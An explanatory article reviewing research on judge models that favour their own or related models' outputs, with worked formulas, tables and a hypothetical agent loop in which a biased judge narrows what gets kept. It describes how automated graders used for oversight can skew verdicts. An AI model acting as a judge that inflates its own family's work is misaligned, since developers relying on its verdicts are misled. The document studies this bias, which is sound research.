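# Self-preference of judge models and the narrowing of open-ended agent behaviour

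## Judge models and open-ended loops

A judge model, or judge, is a language model instructed to score one piece of output or choose between two. The output usually comes from another language model, the generator, and can be an answer to a question, an essay, a program or the record of what a software agent did. Judges now do much of the routine grading in AI development. Their uses include comparing models, supplying rewards for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and filtering machine-written training data, according to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

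Several studies have found that judge models favour text written by themselves or by a related model, though researchers disagree about how much of this preference is bias and how much reflects the quality of the text. On a leaderboard, the preference changes a score. It could have a larger effect in an open-ended loop, which has no fixed task or end point, because the judge decides which outputs are used in the next round.

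### Grading without an answer key

People can grade open-ended writing by hand, but this is slow and expensive, and graders disagree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE are cheap, but they count the words an output shares with a reference text, which somebody has to write first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) faced both limits when comparing chatbots in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. One of their test questions asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. No program can check the replies against an answer key, because two excellent posts may have hardly a phrase in common. The team had GPT-4 judge the chatbots' replies instead, and its verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

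*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the judging procedure as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes n candidates and returns a result R. With one candidate, the result is usually a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge takes two candidates and names the better one or declares a tie. A judge can also take a longer list and return a ranking or a selection.

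Numeric scoring requires fewer judgments than pairwise comparison, since a thousand candidates need only a thousand scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that sorting N texts by pairwise comparison takes on the order of N² comparisons, because the verdicts can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A). For a thousand candidates that means 499,500 comparisons, or twice as many if each pair is repeated in the opposite order. But a judge that grades answers one at a time may miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected its absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Pairwise choices also agree better with human preferences, according to earlier work reviewed in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Some of that agreement could come from a shared weakness,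 since side-by-side comparison makes both models and people more susceptible to length and tone.

### Self-preference and family preference

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. "Preference" here describes a pattern in the verdicts and implies nothing about feelings. Self-preference is hard to identify mainly because a strong model that rates its own essays above a weak model's may be right. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave themselves higher win rates than human voters gave them, but declined to call this a bias because they had little data and the differences were small.

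Family preference is the extra support a judge model gives to outputs from other models in its developer's line, as when one Qwen model favours another's text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports an average family preference of 6.7 percentage points in a panel of four model families where no judge evaluated its own output.

Studies repeatedly find two other biases in judge models. Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular position, often the first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that one position's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and by 19.2 with Qwen 3 8B. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports a length bias of 11.3 points in GPT-4o-mini, relative to human raters, and a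 slight bias in the opposite direction in Qwen2.5-7B.

Self-preference and family preference depend on the pairing of judge and author, while position bias and length bias don't depend on who wrote the answers. If a Gemma judge replaces a Qwen judge, the new judge may well also favour long answers, but the family preference will shift from Qwen's text to Gemma's. An experimenter can deal with position bias by showing the judge both orders and counting a split verdict as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. Authorship is harder to control for because, as they noted, one cannot readily rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

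One suspected cause of self-preference is familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes the suspicion that judges might favour responses they are more "familiar" with over those that are factually better. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when the model can predict the text more easily. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token. At a perplexity of 4, the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely tokens. In the data of Awuni and colleagues, the average log-probability was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for text from other families, which gives perplexities of roughly 2 and 4.

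### Open-endedness depends on an observer

Researchers in artificial life have long disagreed about how to define open-endedness, for which biological evolution is the usual example. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines it relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as designs, programs, scientific papers or an agent's behaviours, and the observer uses a statistical model to predict later artefacts from earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

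Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts, and E for the average over chance. The two conditions are then:

- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. More history makes any given future artefact easier to predict.

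A television showing random static fails the first condition because the observer soon learns how the static is distributed and then sees nothing new. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels fails the second, because having seen earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues treat the choice of observer as an important free parameter. They give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find each design new but could never learn the principles behind it. An aerospace engineering student would be surprised by the designs and also understand them, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand every design and find none of them new. The observer also determines what counts as interesting by choosing which errors to count.

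For AI research, they give priority to human observers. They also allow for a proxy observer inside the system, whose feedback steers what the system makes next. They propose language models for this role, arguing that training on so much human writing has given these models a sense of what people find interesting. A judge model whose verdicts steer a loop is therefore a proxy observer, and its assessment of what is new may differ from that of a person outside the system.

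If judge models favour low-perplexity text, as suspected, they are poorly suited to judging novelty in an open-ended loop. Novelty requires artefacts that the observer predicts poorly, whereas such a judge would reward text that it predicts well. A strange discovery can still be described in plain, predictable prose, so the two are not strictly contradictory. But a judge that reads a written report can assess the discovery only through that prose.

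### One turn of a loop

An open-ended loop repeatedly generates, judges and retains candidates, with no fixed goal or end point. In an invented example, a developer puts an agent (a language model with access to tools) into a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that holds some years of weather logs, a Python interpreter, a simple audio program and a broken printer service. The developer gives the agent no task and tells it that it may explore.

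1. **Generate.** The loop starts two runs. In one, the agent writes a script that tabulates the weather logs, tests it, and adds a tidy paragraph of commentary after each step. In the other, it feeds the raw logs to the audio program, gets mostly hiss, changes the speed a few times and comes upon a regular click, which it traces to a failing sensor. Its notes on this are short and rather odd.
2. **Record.** The software saves each run as a trajectory: the agent's actions, what it observed in the sandbox, and its commentary.
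3. **Judge.** The judge receives both trajectories and the question of which is the more interesting exploration. It picks the weather table.
4. **Retain.** Selection is the step that decides which candidates persist. In this loop the winner goes into the archive, the store of retained candidates, and the software deletes the loser.
5. **Build.** On the next turn the loop draws a trajectory from the archive and gives it to the generator as a starting point. The agent adds charts to the weather table, or a forecast. No later run starts from the clicking sensor, because no copy of that run remains.

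A person judging a trajectory may have to review hundreds of steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) cites the high cost of human evaluation as the reason many projects have turned to judge models instead.

The judge may have been right about the weather table, but nothing in the loop could show it to be wrong. If the task had been to repair the printer, anyone could have checked the verdict by seeing whether a page came out. Without a task, the judge's preferences are the only standard. Writing criteria into the judge's instructions helps up to a point. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that uses a judge for some of its tasks, with instructions that list depth and creativity among other qualities. The judge is the same model that serves as the system's general-purpose "scientist", and that model still decides what counts as creative.

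An ordinary judge also works only from the material it is given. If the trajectory omits the state of a file, the judge cannot open the file to check. You et al. add that when a judge lacks a fact it needs, it relies on its prior expectations and may penalise valid approaches that are new to it, which is a serious defect in a process meant to find new things. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists further weaknesses in judges of trajectories, including a preference for longer trajectories even when the extra steps add nothing and a failure to notice calls to tools that do not exist. Position bias also persists on long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same slot in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

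Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested real agents similar to the one in the sandbox. The agents had a memory and a channel to a human operator, and were told that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Six frontier models of the time were each run three times for ten cycles, with the output of one cycle feeding the next. In all six runs with GPT-5 and o3, the agents took up projects; one devised a variant of an ant-colony algorithm and then looked for bugs in its own code. In all three runs with Claude Opus 4.1, the agent turned to philosophical inquiry into its own nature. Three runs per model is a small number, and most of the models ran at settings that leave little to chance, which by itself would make repeated runs similar. However, those settings cannot fully explain the similarity, because Grok 4 behaved differently in each of its three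 runs even though its randomness setting was zero, as GPT-5's was.

Szeider then had each of the six models take over every finished history and rate its conscious experience on a ten-point scale, as if reporting on itself. The same history could score anywhere from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it. Ratings of experience may well vary more than ratings of quality would, and no judge decided what persisted in those runs. But the runs do suggest that an agent without a task falls back on habits particular to its model, which could be familiar to a judge from the same model or family.

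Suppose the judge in the sandbox loop is the same model as the generator, and its verdicts are biased by a few percentage points towards the kind of run that model usually produces. In a single comparison, the run with the clicking sensor is slightly less likely to win than it should be. In the loop, the verdict also determines what later runs start from, and the same bias applies when those runs are judged. The effect could build up until the archive holds little besides well-annotated tables. It could also disappear if the generator produces enough variety on every turn, or if the best unusual runs win by margins too wide for a few points to overturn. Researchers have often measured this bias in single verdicts, but they have seldom tested whether it changes how a loop develops by running one.

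## Measuring a judge's preference for its own outputs

A judge model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, judge its own solutions to 500 mathematics problems against those of other models. It chose its own solution in 86.4% of the comparisons with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, but in only 15.8% of those with GPT-4o. The judge and the problems were the same, so the difference came from the opponents. When only one solution was correct and the judge chose its own over Mistral-7B's, its own was correct 99.1% of the time.

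A count of self-votes therefore cannot measure self-preference without an estimate of quality independent of the judge. Researchers have tried answer keys, the verdicts of other models, and pairs of answers matched for quality. Some instead fit regressions to the verdicts of a panel of judges, which can also estimate family preference. The same judge can look heavily biased on one measure and neutral on another.

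### Tasks with an answer key

Chen, Wei and colleagues used three kinds of task whose answers a computer can check: mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions sampled from MMLU, and short Python programming exercises (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

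The models that did best at the tasks also voted for themselves most often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. But they were the more accurate judges too, so much of their self-voting was earned. To separate the earned votes from the rest, the team kept only the comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two rates:

- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of the judge's self-votes in which its own answer was the correct one.
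- The harmful self-preference propensity is the share of cases with a wrong answer from the judge and a correct one from its opponent in which the judge still chose its own.

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate ratio of about 97% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Both can be high because the legitimate ratio is a share of all the judge's votes for itself, while harmful propensity is a share of only the cases where its own answer was wrong. Suppose that exactly one answer is correct in each of 100 comparisons, and that the judge's own answer is the correct one in 95 of them. If the judge votes for itself in 93 of those 95 and in 4 of the other 5, its legitimate ratio is 93 out of 97 (96%) and its harmful propensity is 4 out of 5 (80%).

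Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's correct one, tended to rise with ability on the mathematics and general-knowledge tasks. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to prefer their own answer. On the mathematics problems, this propensity was 57.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest Qwen judge, and 86.2% for the largest.

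The exact percentages may be unreliable. Strong models give few wrong answers to study, and the published average weights every opponent equally, regardless of how many cases each one contributes. The tables are also slightly inconsistent. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's legitimate ratio and harmful propensity against Phi-3.5 are both 100%. The definitions rule this out, because a single wrongful self-vote would bring the legitimate ratio below 100%.

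A model that solved a problem wrongly may have misunderstood it, and the same misunderstanding could lead it to misjudge anyone's solution. A harmful propensity of 86% therefore shows that the judge failed to spot its own errors, but not that it failed because the errors were its own.

### Subtracting a gold judgment

For tasks with no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a "gold judgment", the combined verdict of three models that take no other part in the comparison (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The paper's DBG score, short for the difference between the biased and gold judges, is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer minus the share in which the gold judgment picks that judge's answer.

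One of their comparisons shows why the subtraction matters. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answered a set of everyday requests called AlpacaEval. Qwen's answers won 52.3% of the time when Qwen was the judge and 54.5% under the gold judgment. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 percentage points, which suggests that it underrated its own work. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself slightly, because its answers won only 50.0% of the time when Llama was the judge.

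The reasoning behind the score assumes that every answer has a true quality and that the judge adds a bias *b* to its own. Write δ for the quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival's. An unbiased judge then prefers the first with probability σ(δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The DBG score is the average of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

The same bias produces a smaller score when one answer is clearly better. If the two answers are equally good (δ = 0), a bias of 0.4 raises the judge's preference from 50% to about 60%. If δ is 3, the same bias raises it from 95.3% to 96.8%. A low DBG score can therefore mean that the judge has little bias or that the answers differed too much in quality for its bias to have much effect.

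The gold judgment is also an estimate. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had people judge 100 of the pairs, the better model's overall win rate was similar under the gold judgment (66%) and the human one (63%), but the two agreed on only 74 of the pairs. Many of the reported DBG scores are no larger than that three-point gap, so their sign is uncertain.

The smallest models had the largest scores. With Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent, the score fell from 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased and recommended them as judges. Their conclusion seems to contradict the finding that strong models favour their own mistakes more often, but the contradiction depends on what the score counts.

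### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked how a judge treats an equally bad answer that it did not write. They begin by splitting the bias into parts. The judge's vote for its own answer is a probability between 0 and 1, averaged over both orders of presentation. The other terms are:

- **Acc**, the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is really the better one, according to an answer key or a gold judgment.
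- **ILSP** (illegitimate self-preference), the judge's average vote for its own answer when that answer is worse.
- **LSP** (legitimate self-preference), its average vote for its own answer when that answer is better.

The judge's overall vote for itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. If it judged perfectly, this would equal Acc. Subtracting Acc and rearranging gives

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

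The first product is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly prefers its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly prefers the other answer. Suppose a judge's answers are better in 60% of comparisons (Acc = 0.6), with an ILSP of 0.4 and an LSP of 0.8. The first product is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the second is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the bias is 0.04. Because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, a judge that makes many of both can look almost fair.

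This bias is essentially the DBG score in another notation, and both can be high even when a judge has no preference for its own answers. A judge that chooses at random has an ILSP and LSP of 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − Acc. If its own answers should win 8% of the time, its bias is 42 points. The smallest Qwen model, with a DBG score of 41.7, looks very much like this case. Roytburg and colleagues found that it gave 49.8% of its vote to its own answers when they were worse, and almost exactly the same share to other models' worse answers.

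They correct for this by using only the comparisons in which the judge's own answer is worse. The judge first compares its inferior answer with a reference answer. It then compares the same reference with an answer from a third model, the proxy, that was also inferior to the reference on that question. The question is equally hard in both comparisons, but the judge wrote neither answer in the second. Subtracting the vote for the proxy's answer from the vote for the judge's own gives the surplus that might come from authorship.

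In the worked example, the judge gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 0.40. If it gives equally inferior proxy answers an average of 0.35, the surplus is only 0.05. The remaining 0.35 is ordinary error that the judge would have made regardless of who wrote the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments, covering 9 datasets and 16 models. One set was by Chen, Wei and colleagues, and another was by Chen, Wang and colleagues. The other two used news summaries and answers to reading-comprehension questions. The table gives some of the results.

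| Judge | Task | Vote for own inferior answer | Surplus over proxy (points) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 | 873 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 | 210 |
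| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B looked about equally biased before the correction, but afterwards one has more than three times the surplus of the other. The correction also reverses the effect of size. On AlpacaEval, the surplus is close to zero or negative for the three smallest Qwen judges, then rises to 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points for those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, it rises with each increase in size, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion model to 19.3 for the 72-billion one. Small judges had large DBG scores mainly because they judged badly, whereas larger judges err less, but with more of their error favouring their own outputs.

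The control depends on how closely the proxy's answer matches the judge's in quality. An answer labelled "inferior to the reference" may be slightly or much worse than the reference, and on open-ended tasks other models assign that label. Mismatched quality may explain an odd result for news summaries, where GPT-4 supported other models' inferior summaries about 20 points more than its own. Its proxies included the newer Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may well have been better than GPT-4's.

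On factual questions, some of the surplus could come from the judge's error about the answer rather than from authorship. A judge whose own answer is wrongly C will tend to favour any response that reaches C, which its own response does and a proxy's may not. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only the proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tasks with answer keys, the surplus hardly changed for Qwen2.5-32B (11.6 to 11.8 points), fell for Qwen2.5-72B (12.8 to 7.9) and tripled for Llama-3.3-70B (4.4 to 13.5). Some judges therefore still show a surplus when the answer is the same and only the wording and reasoning differ, but the size of the surplus in any one row is not very stable.

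### What the 89.6% figure measures

The paper describes its best-known number, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. The abstract attaches it to the roughly half of earlier findings that remain statistically significant, which implies that they contain most of the measured self-preference. The introduction instead attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty in the judge. The conclusion matches the introduction and puts the part that exceeds the control at 10.4%.

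The paper's main table supports the second reading. For each judge and dataset, it lists the percentage by which the vote for the judge's own inferior answer shrinks when the proxy vote is subtracted. For Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, the vote falls from 39.1 to 6.8, a reduction of 82.6%. The reductions average 89.6% over the 50 rows that do not concern news summaries.

The figure averages percentages across rows, so a row with 20 examples counts as much as one with 2,341. Rows with a negative surplus count as reductions of more than 100%, and capping them at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. In absolute terms, the judges in those 50 rows gave their own inferior answers an average vote of about 39%, and the average surplus over the proxy was about 5 percentage points.

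The surplus is positive and statistically significant in 28 of the table's 54 rows, and in several it exceeds 10 points, so the figure does not mean that nine judges in ten are unbiased. The part that the control removes is also error. In an open-ended loop, a judge that often votes for bad outputs will add some of them to the archive. But the judge would make these errors about any model's outputs, so they do not by themselves favour its own model, as the surplus does.

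### Pairs of equal quality

All of these measures require knowing which answer is better, and in a loop without a task there may be no accepted way to tell. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by finding pairs of answers that are about equally good and testing whether the judge still favours its own.

Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. One such pair came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, which both advised cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it. Three human experts sorted 1,000 deliberately difficult answers into groups of equal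 quality, and the automatic method agreed with them on 79.8% of pairs.

Each judge then compared its own answer with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted a vote for an answer only if the judge picked it both times. As a baseline, the judge also compared pairs written by two other models, with one answer in each pair arbitrarily chosen as the target. The self-preference score is the rate of votes for the judge's own answer minus the rate of votes for the target.

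Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, 0.307. It firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.226. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured those of other models, and three showed no clear preference. The average over all twenty is below 0.02, so the group as a whole shows little self-preference.

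The baseline does not subtract general tastes in style and length, as Yang and colleagues say it does, because their definition counts each pair from both sides. If the judge consistently prefers answer X to answer Y, the pair adds one consistent vote when X is the target and none when Y is. The baseline therefore always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent, whatever its tastes. A judge that favours bulleted lists and also writes them would get a high self-preference score even if authorship had no effect on its choices.

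The baseline shows how often the order of the answers decides the verdict. Llama-3.2-3B has a baseline of 0.007, so it was consistent on fewer than 2% of the pairs and changed its verdict with the order on nearly all the rest. Its score of almost exactly zero therefore doesn't show that it is fair. To catch such cases, the team also tests each judge on pairs with a wide gap in quality and requires at least 80% correct choices.

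The low score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has more than one explanation. Two answers count as equal here if GPT-5 and Gemini rate them as equal. If those two models rate Claude's answers higher than Claude does as a judge, the result will look like self-criticism.

None of these four studies tests a judge released in 2026, and the older results are a poor guide to how a newer judge would behave. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.226, while an earlier version, V3-0324, scored 0.024 in the same experiment. Anyone building a loop would have to measure self-preference in the version of the judge that the loop uses.

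### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning first reduced harmful self-preference on all three tasks for all five judges they tested this way. In one of the largest reductions, on the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong solution over a correct one in 56.9% of cases when it answered immediately and in 19.3% after roughly a hundred tokens of reasoning.

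They also tested models trained to reason at much greater length, and the average rate fell again for all five judges on all three tasks, though sometimes only slightly. For the long-reasoning counterpart of Qwen2.5-7B, it fell to 17.0% on the mathematics problems. This second step is weaker evidence because the long-reasoning judges are different models with the same underlying architecture, and they were judging their own answers, so the judge, the answers and the set of mistakes all changed at once.

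Roytburg and colleagues repeated the first step with their control and called the effect inconsistent. Both studies used the same five judges, so the averages below, calculated from the published results, can be compared.

| Task | Own wrong answer preferred to a correct one (Chen, Wei and colleagues) | Surplus over proxy, in points (Roytburg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2% at once, 29.3% after reasoning | 2.1 at once, 8.5 after reasoning |
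| MMLU | 65.9% at once, 54.1% after reasoning | 12.8 at once, 2.7 after reasoning |
| MBPP+ | 52.2% at once, 32.0% after reasoning | 4.8 at once, 2.1 after reasoning |

Reasoning clearly helps a judge detect when its own answer is wrong, but the surplus need not change if reasoning helps just as much with other models' wrong answers. The surplus grew on the mathematics problems, mostly because of two Qwen judges, and shrank on the other two tasks.

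The results are more favourable to reasoning than Roytburg and colleagues' summary suggests, which mentions a rise in self-preference on MMLU. That rise was in the uncorrected vote, for four of the five judges. The surplus fell for all five judges on MMLU, and in 11 of 15 cases across the three tasks. But the sets of examples differed greatly in size (for Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU, 70 without reasoning and 785 with it), so some of these changes may reflect which questions each set contained.

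Results from open-ended tasks do not show a large benefit from reasoning. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. The ordinary version had a DBG score of 2.6 points, and the two reasoning versions scored 4.8 and 0.6. However, the model that scored 0.6, QwQ-32B, had little room to overrate its own answers because they won more than 92% of their comparisons. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 0.124 and the ordinary version 0.090, a gap too small to distinguish from chance given the sampling error they report.

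## Preference for the judge's model family and for similar models

A developer can rule out self-preference in the strict sense by having one model write and a different model judge. The two may still be related through a shared developer, training data or underlying model. Most studies that looked for a bias towards related models found it in some families but not in others, and one found none.

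### Comparing judges on the same answers

Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 open-ended English prompts, which makes six pairs of answers per prompt. One judge from each family then compared every pair in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own text. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, each answer got half a point.

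Let P(j, c) be the average support that the judge from family j gives to answers from family c. A value of 0.5 means that those answers win half their comparisons. Awuni and colleagues split this support into four parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

- μ is the overall average. It equals 0.5, because each comparison divides one point between two answers.
- a_j is the general generosity of judge j. It is zero here, since a judge cannot support one answer in a pair without withholding support from the other.
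- b_c is how far family c's answers do better or worse than average with the whole panel.
- γ_jc is the support that judge j gives to family c beyond what the other terms predict. When the judge and the answers come from the same family f, this term is γ_ff, the family preference.

The obvious way to measure γ_ff is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. In a table with one row per judge and one column per candidate family, this comparison stays within a row. The four cells of a row average 0.5 and so sum to 2, which means that the other three cells average (2 − P(f, f))/3. The difference is

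P(f, f) − (2 − P(f, f))/3 = 4/3 × (P(f, f) − 0.5) = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff).

The result still includes the quality term b_f, so a judge looks biased when other models in its family write good answers, even if every other judge rates those answers just as highly.

Awuni and colleagues compare cells within a column instead. For Qwen's answers, for example, they subtract the average support of the three other judges from the support of the Qwen judge. b_f is the same in every cell of the column, so it cancels. The γ terms in a column sum to zero, so the other three average −γ_ff/3, and the difference is 4/3 × γ_ff. The table shows both methods; the row figures for Gemma and Llama follow from the published averages.

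| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference within the row | Difference within the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The row comparison makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral, but the column comparison gives both a lift of 0.076. The row figures mostly track the strength of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95. Both methods give the same average over the four families, 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084), because the quality terms sum to zero. The row comparison therefore measures the size of the panel's preference correctly but attributes it to the wrong families.

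The additive model also assumes that a family's quality counts equally with every judge, but some judges separate good answers from bad ones more sharply than others. Yi's answers were the weakest, and the other three judges gave them 0.421. A judge that chose at random would give them 0.5, a lift of 0.079 without any preference for Yi. The Yi judge gave them 0.497, and it reversed its verdict on 53.4% of pairs when the two answers were swapped, so position decided many of its choices. Some of Yi's lift may well come from poor judging.

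The opposite could be true of Qwen, which had the strongest answers and the most consistent judge. Removing the Qwen judge lowers the average lift to 0.037, a larger drop than removing any other judge causes. Gemma's lift is harder to explain away, because an indifferent judge would have raised the support for Gemma's answers from 0.459 to at most 0.5, and the Gemma judge gave them 0.543.

Position bias also hides part of any real preference. Across the panel, 55.4% of pairs got different winners when the order was swapped, and these count as ties. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 0.211. However, many more of those pairs came from Qwen's judge than from Gemma's, so 0.211 is not an estimate corrected for position bias.

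### Human labels, predictability and the make-up of the panel

To test other explanations, Awuni and colleagues fitted regressions that predict an answer's support from whether the model that wrote it belongs to the judge's family. The family coefficient was 0.270 with no other variables and 0.301 with controls for quality, length, similarity of style and other factors. At 0.301, sharing a family with the judge multiplies an answer's odds of support by about 1.35.

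Most of their quality measures came from the same panel of judges, so the team also collected human labels. Two annotators who did not know which model wrote each answer agreed on a label for 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of these matched the judges' data. On that subset, the family coefficient was 0.370 without the human label in the regression and 0.382 with it. If the judges had favoured related models only because their answers were better, adding the human label should have lowered the coefficient. But the two annotators disagreed on a third of the original pairs, and controlling for a noisy measure of quality removes only part of quality's influence.

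Predictability made a large difference. The team calculated the judge's average log-probability per token over the first 400 characters of each answer, then added to the regression how much more predictable each answer was than its opponent. This reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, and the odds multiplier from about 1.35 to 1.12. The remaining family effect was still statistically significant (p = 0.006).

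This drop does not show that predictability causes 61% of the preference. Clear, conventional prose might be both easier to predict and better, so the judge could be rewarding its quality. Adding a strong predictor to this type of regression can also change the other coefficients, even if that predictor does not explain the effect in question.

Overall text similarity, however, did not predict a judge's support (p = 0.91). The team measured similarity using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar content and style close together. These embeddings capture broad resemblance but may miss habits such as bulleted lists, headings or hedging phrases, so judges could still be responding to those.

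Replacing a balanced panel (one judge from each family) with a panel in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates also changed the outcome in 18.5% of comparisons (95% interval 16.4 to 20.8). Family preference may not explain all of these changes, because judges also differ in accuracy and position bias. A panel of only Gemma judges disagreed with the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, mainly because Gemma's verdicts often depended on the order of the answers.

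The average lift was positive in all 72 combinations of tie rule, prompt source and judge size that the team tried, ranging from 0.039 to 0.231. A repeat at higher numerical precision, on 66 of the prompts and with the smaller judge from each family, gave an average lift of 0.066. That figure may include some self-preference, because the repeat reused the original answers. If the larger judges wrote none of those answers, the smaller models presumably did and were now scoring their own text.

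### Family preference measured against human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, allow for differences in how sharply judges discriminate. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. The same nine models then rated all 5,364 answers on six qualities, including helpfulness and factual correctness, and three trained people rated each answer on the same scales. With slightly different symbols from theirs, the regression is

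rating = α + δ_j + β_j × S + s_j × own + λ_F × relative + η_d + error.

S is the average human rating, and α is a constant. δ_j is how lenient or strict judge j is, and β_j measures how closely its ratings follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "relative" is 1 if another model from its family F did; otherwise they are 0. The last two terms adjust for the quality being rated and for chance. The family preference, λ_F, is how much higher a judge rates a relative's answer than an outsider's answer with the same human rating.

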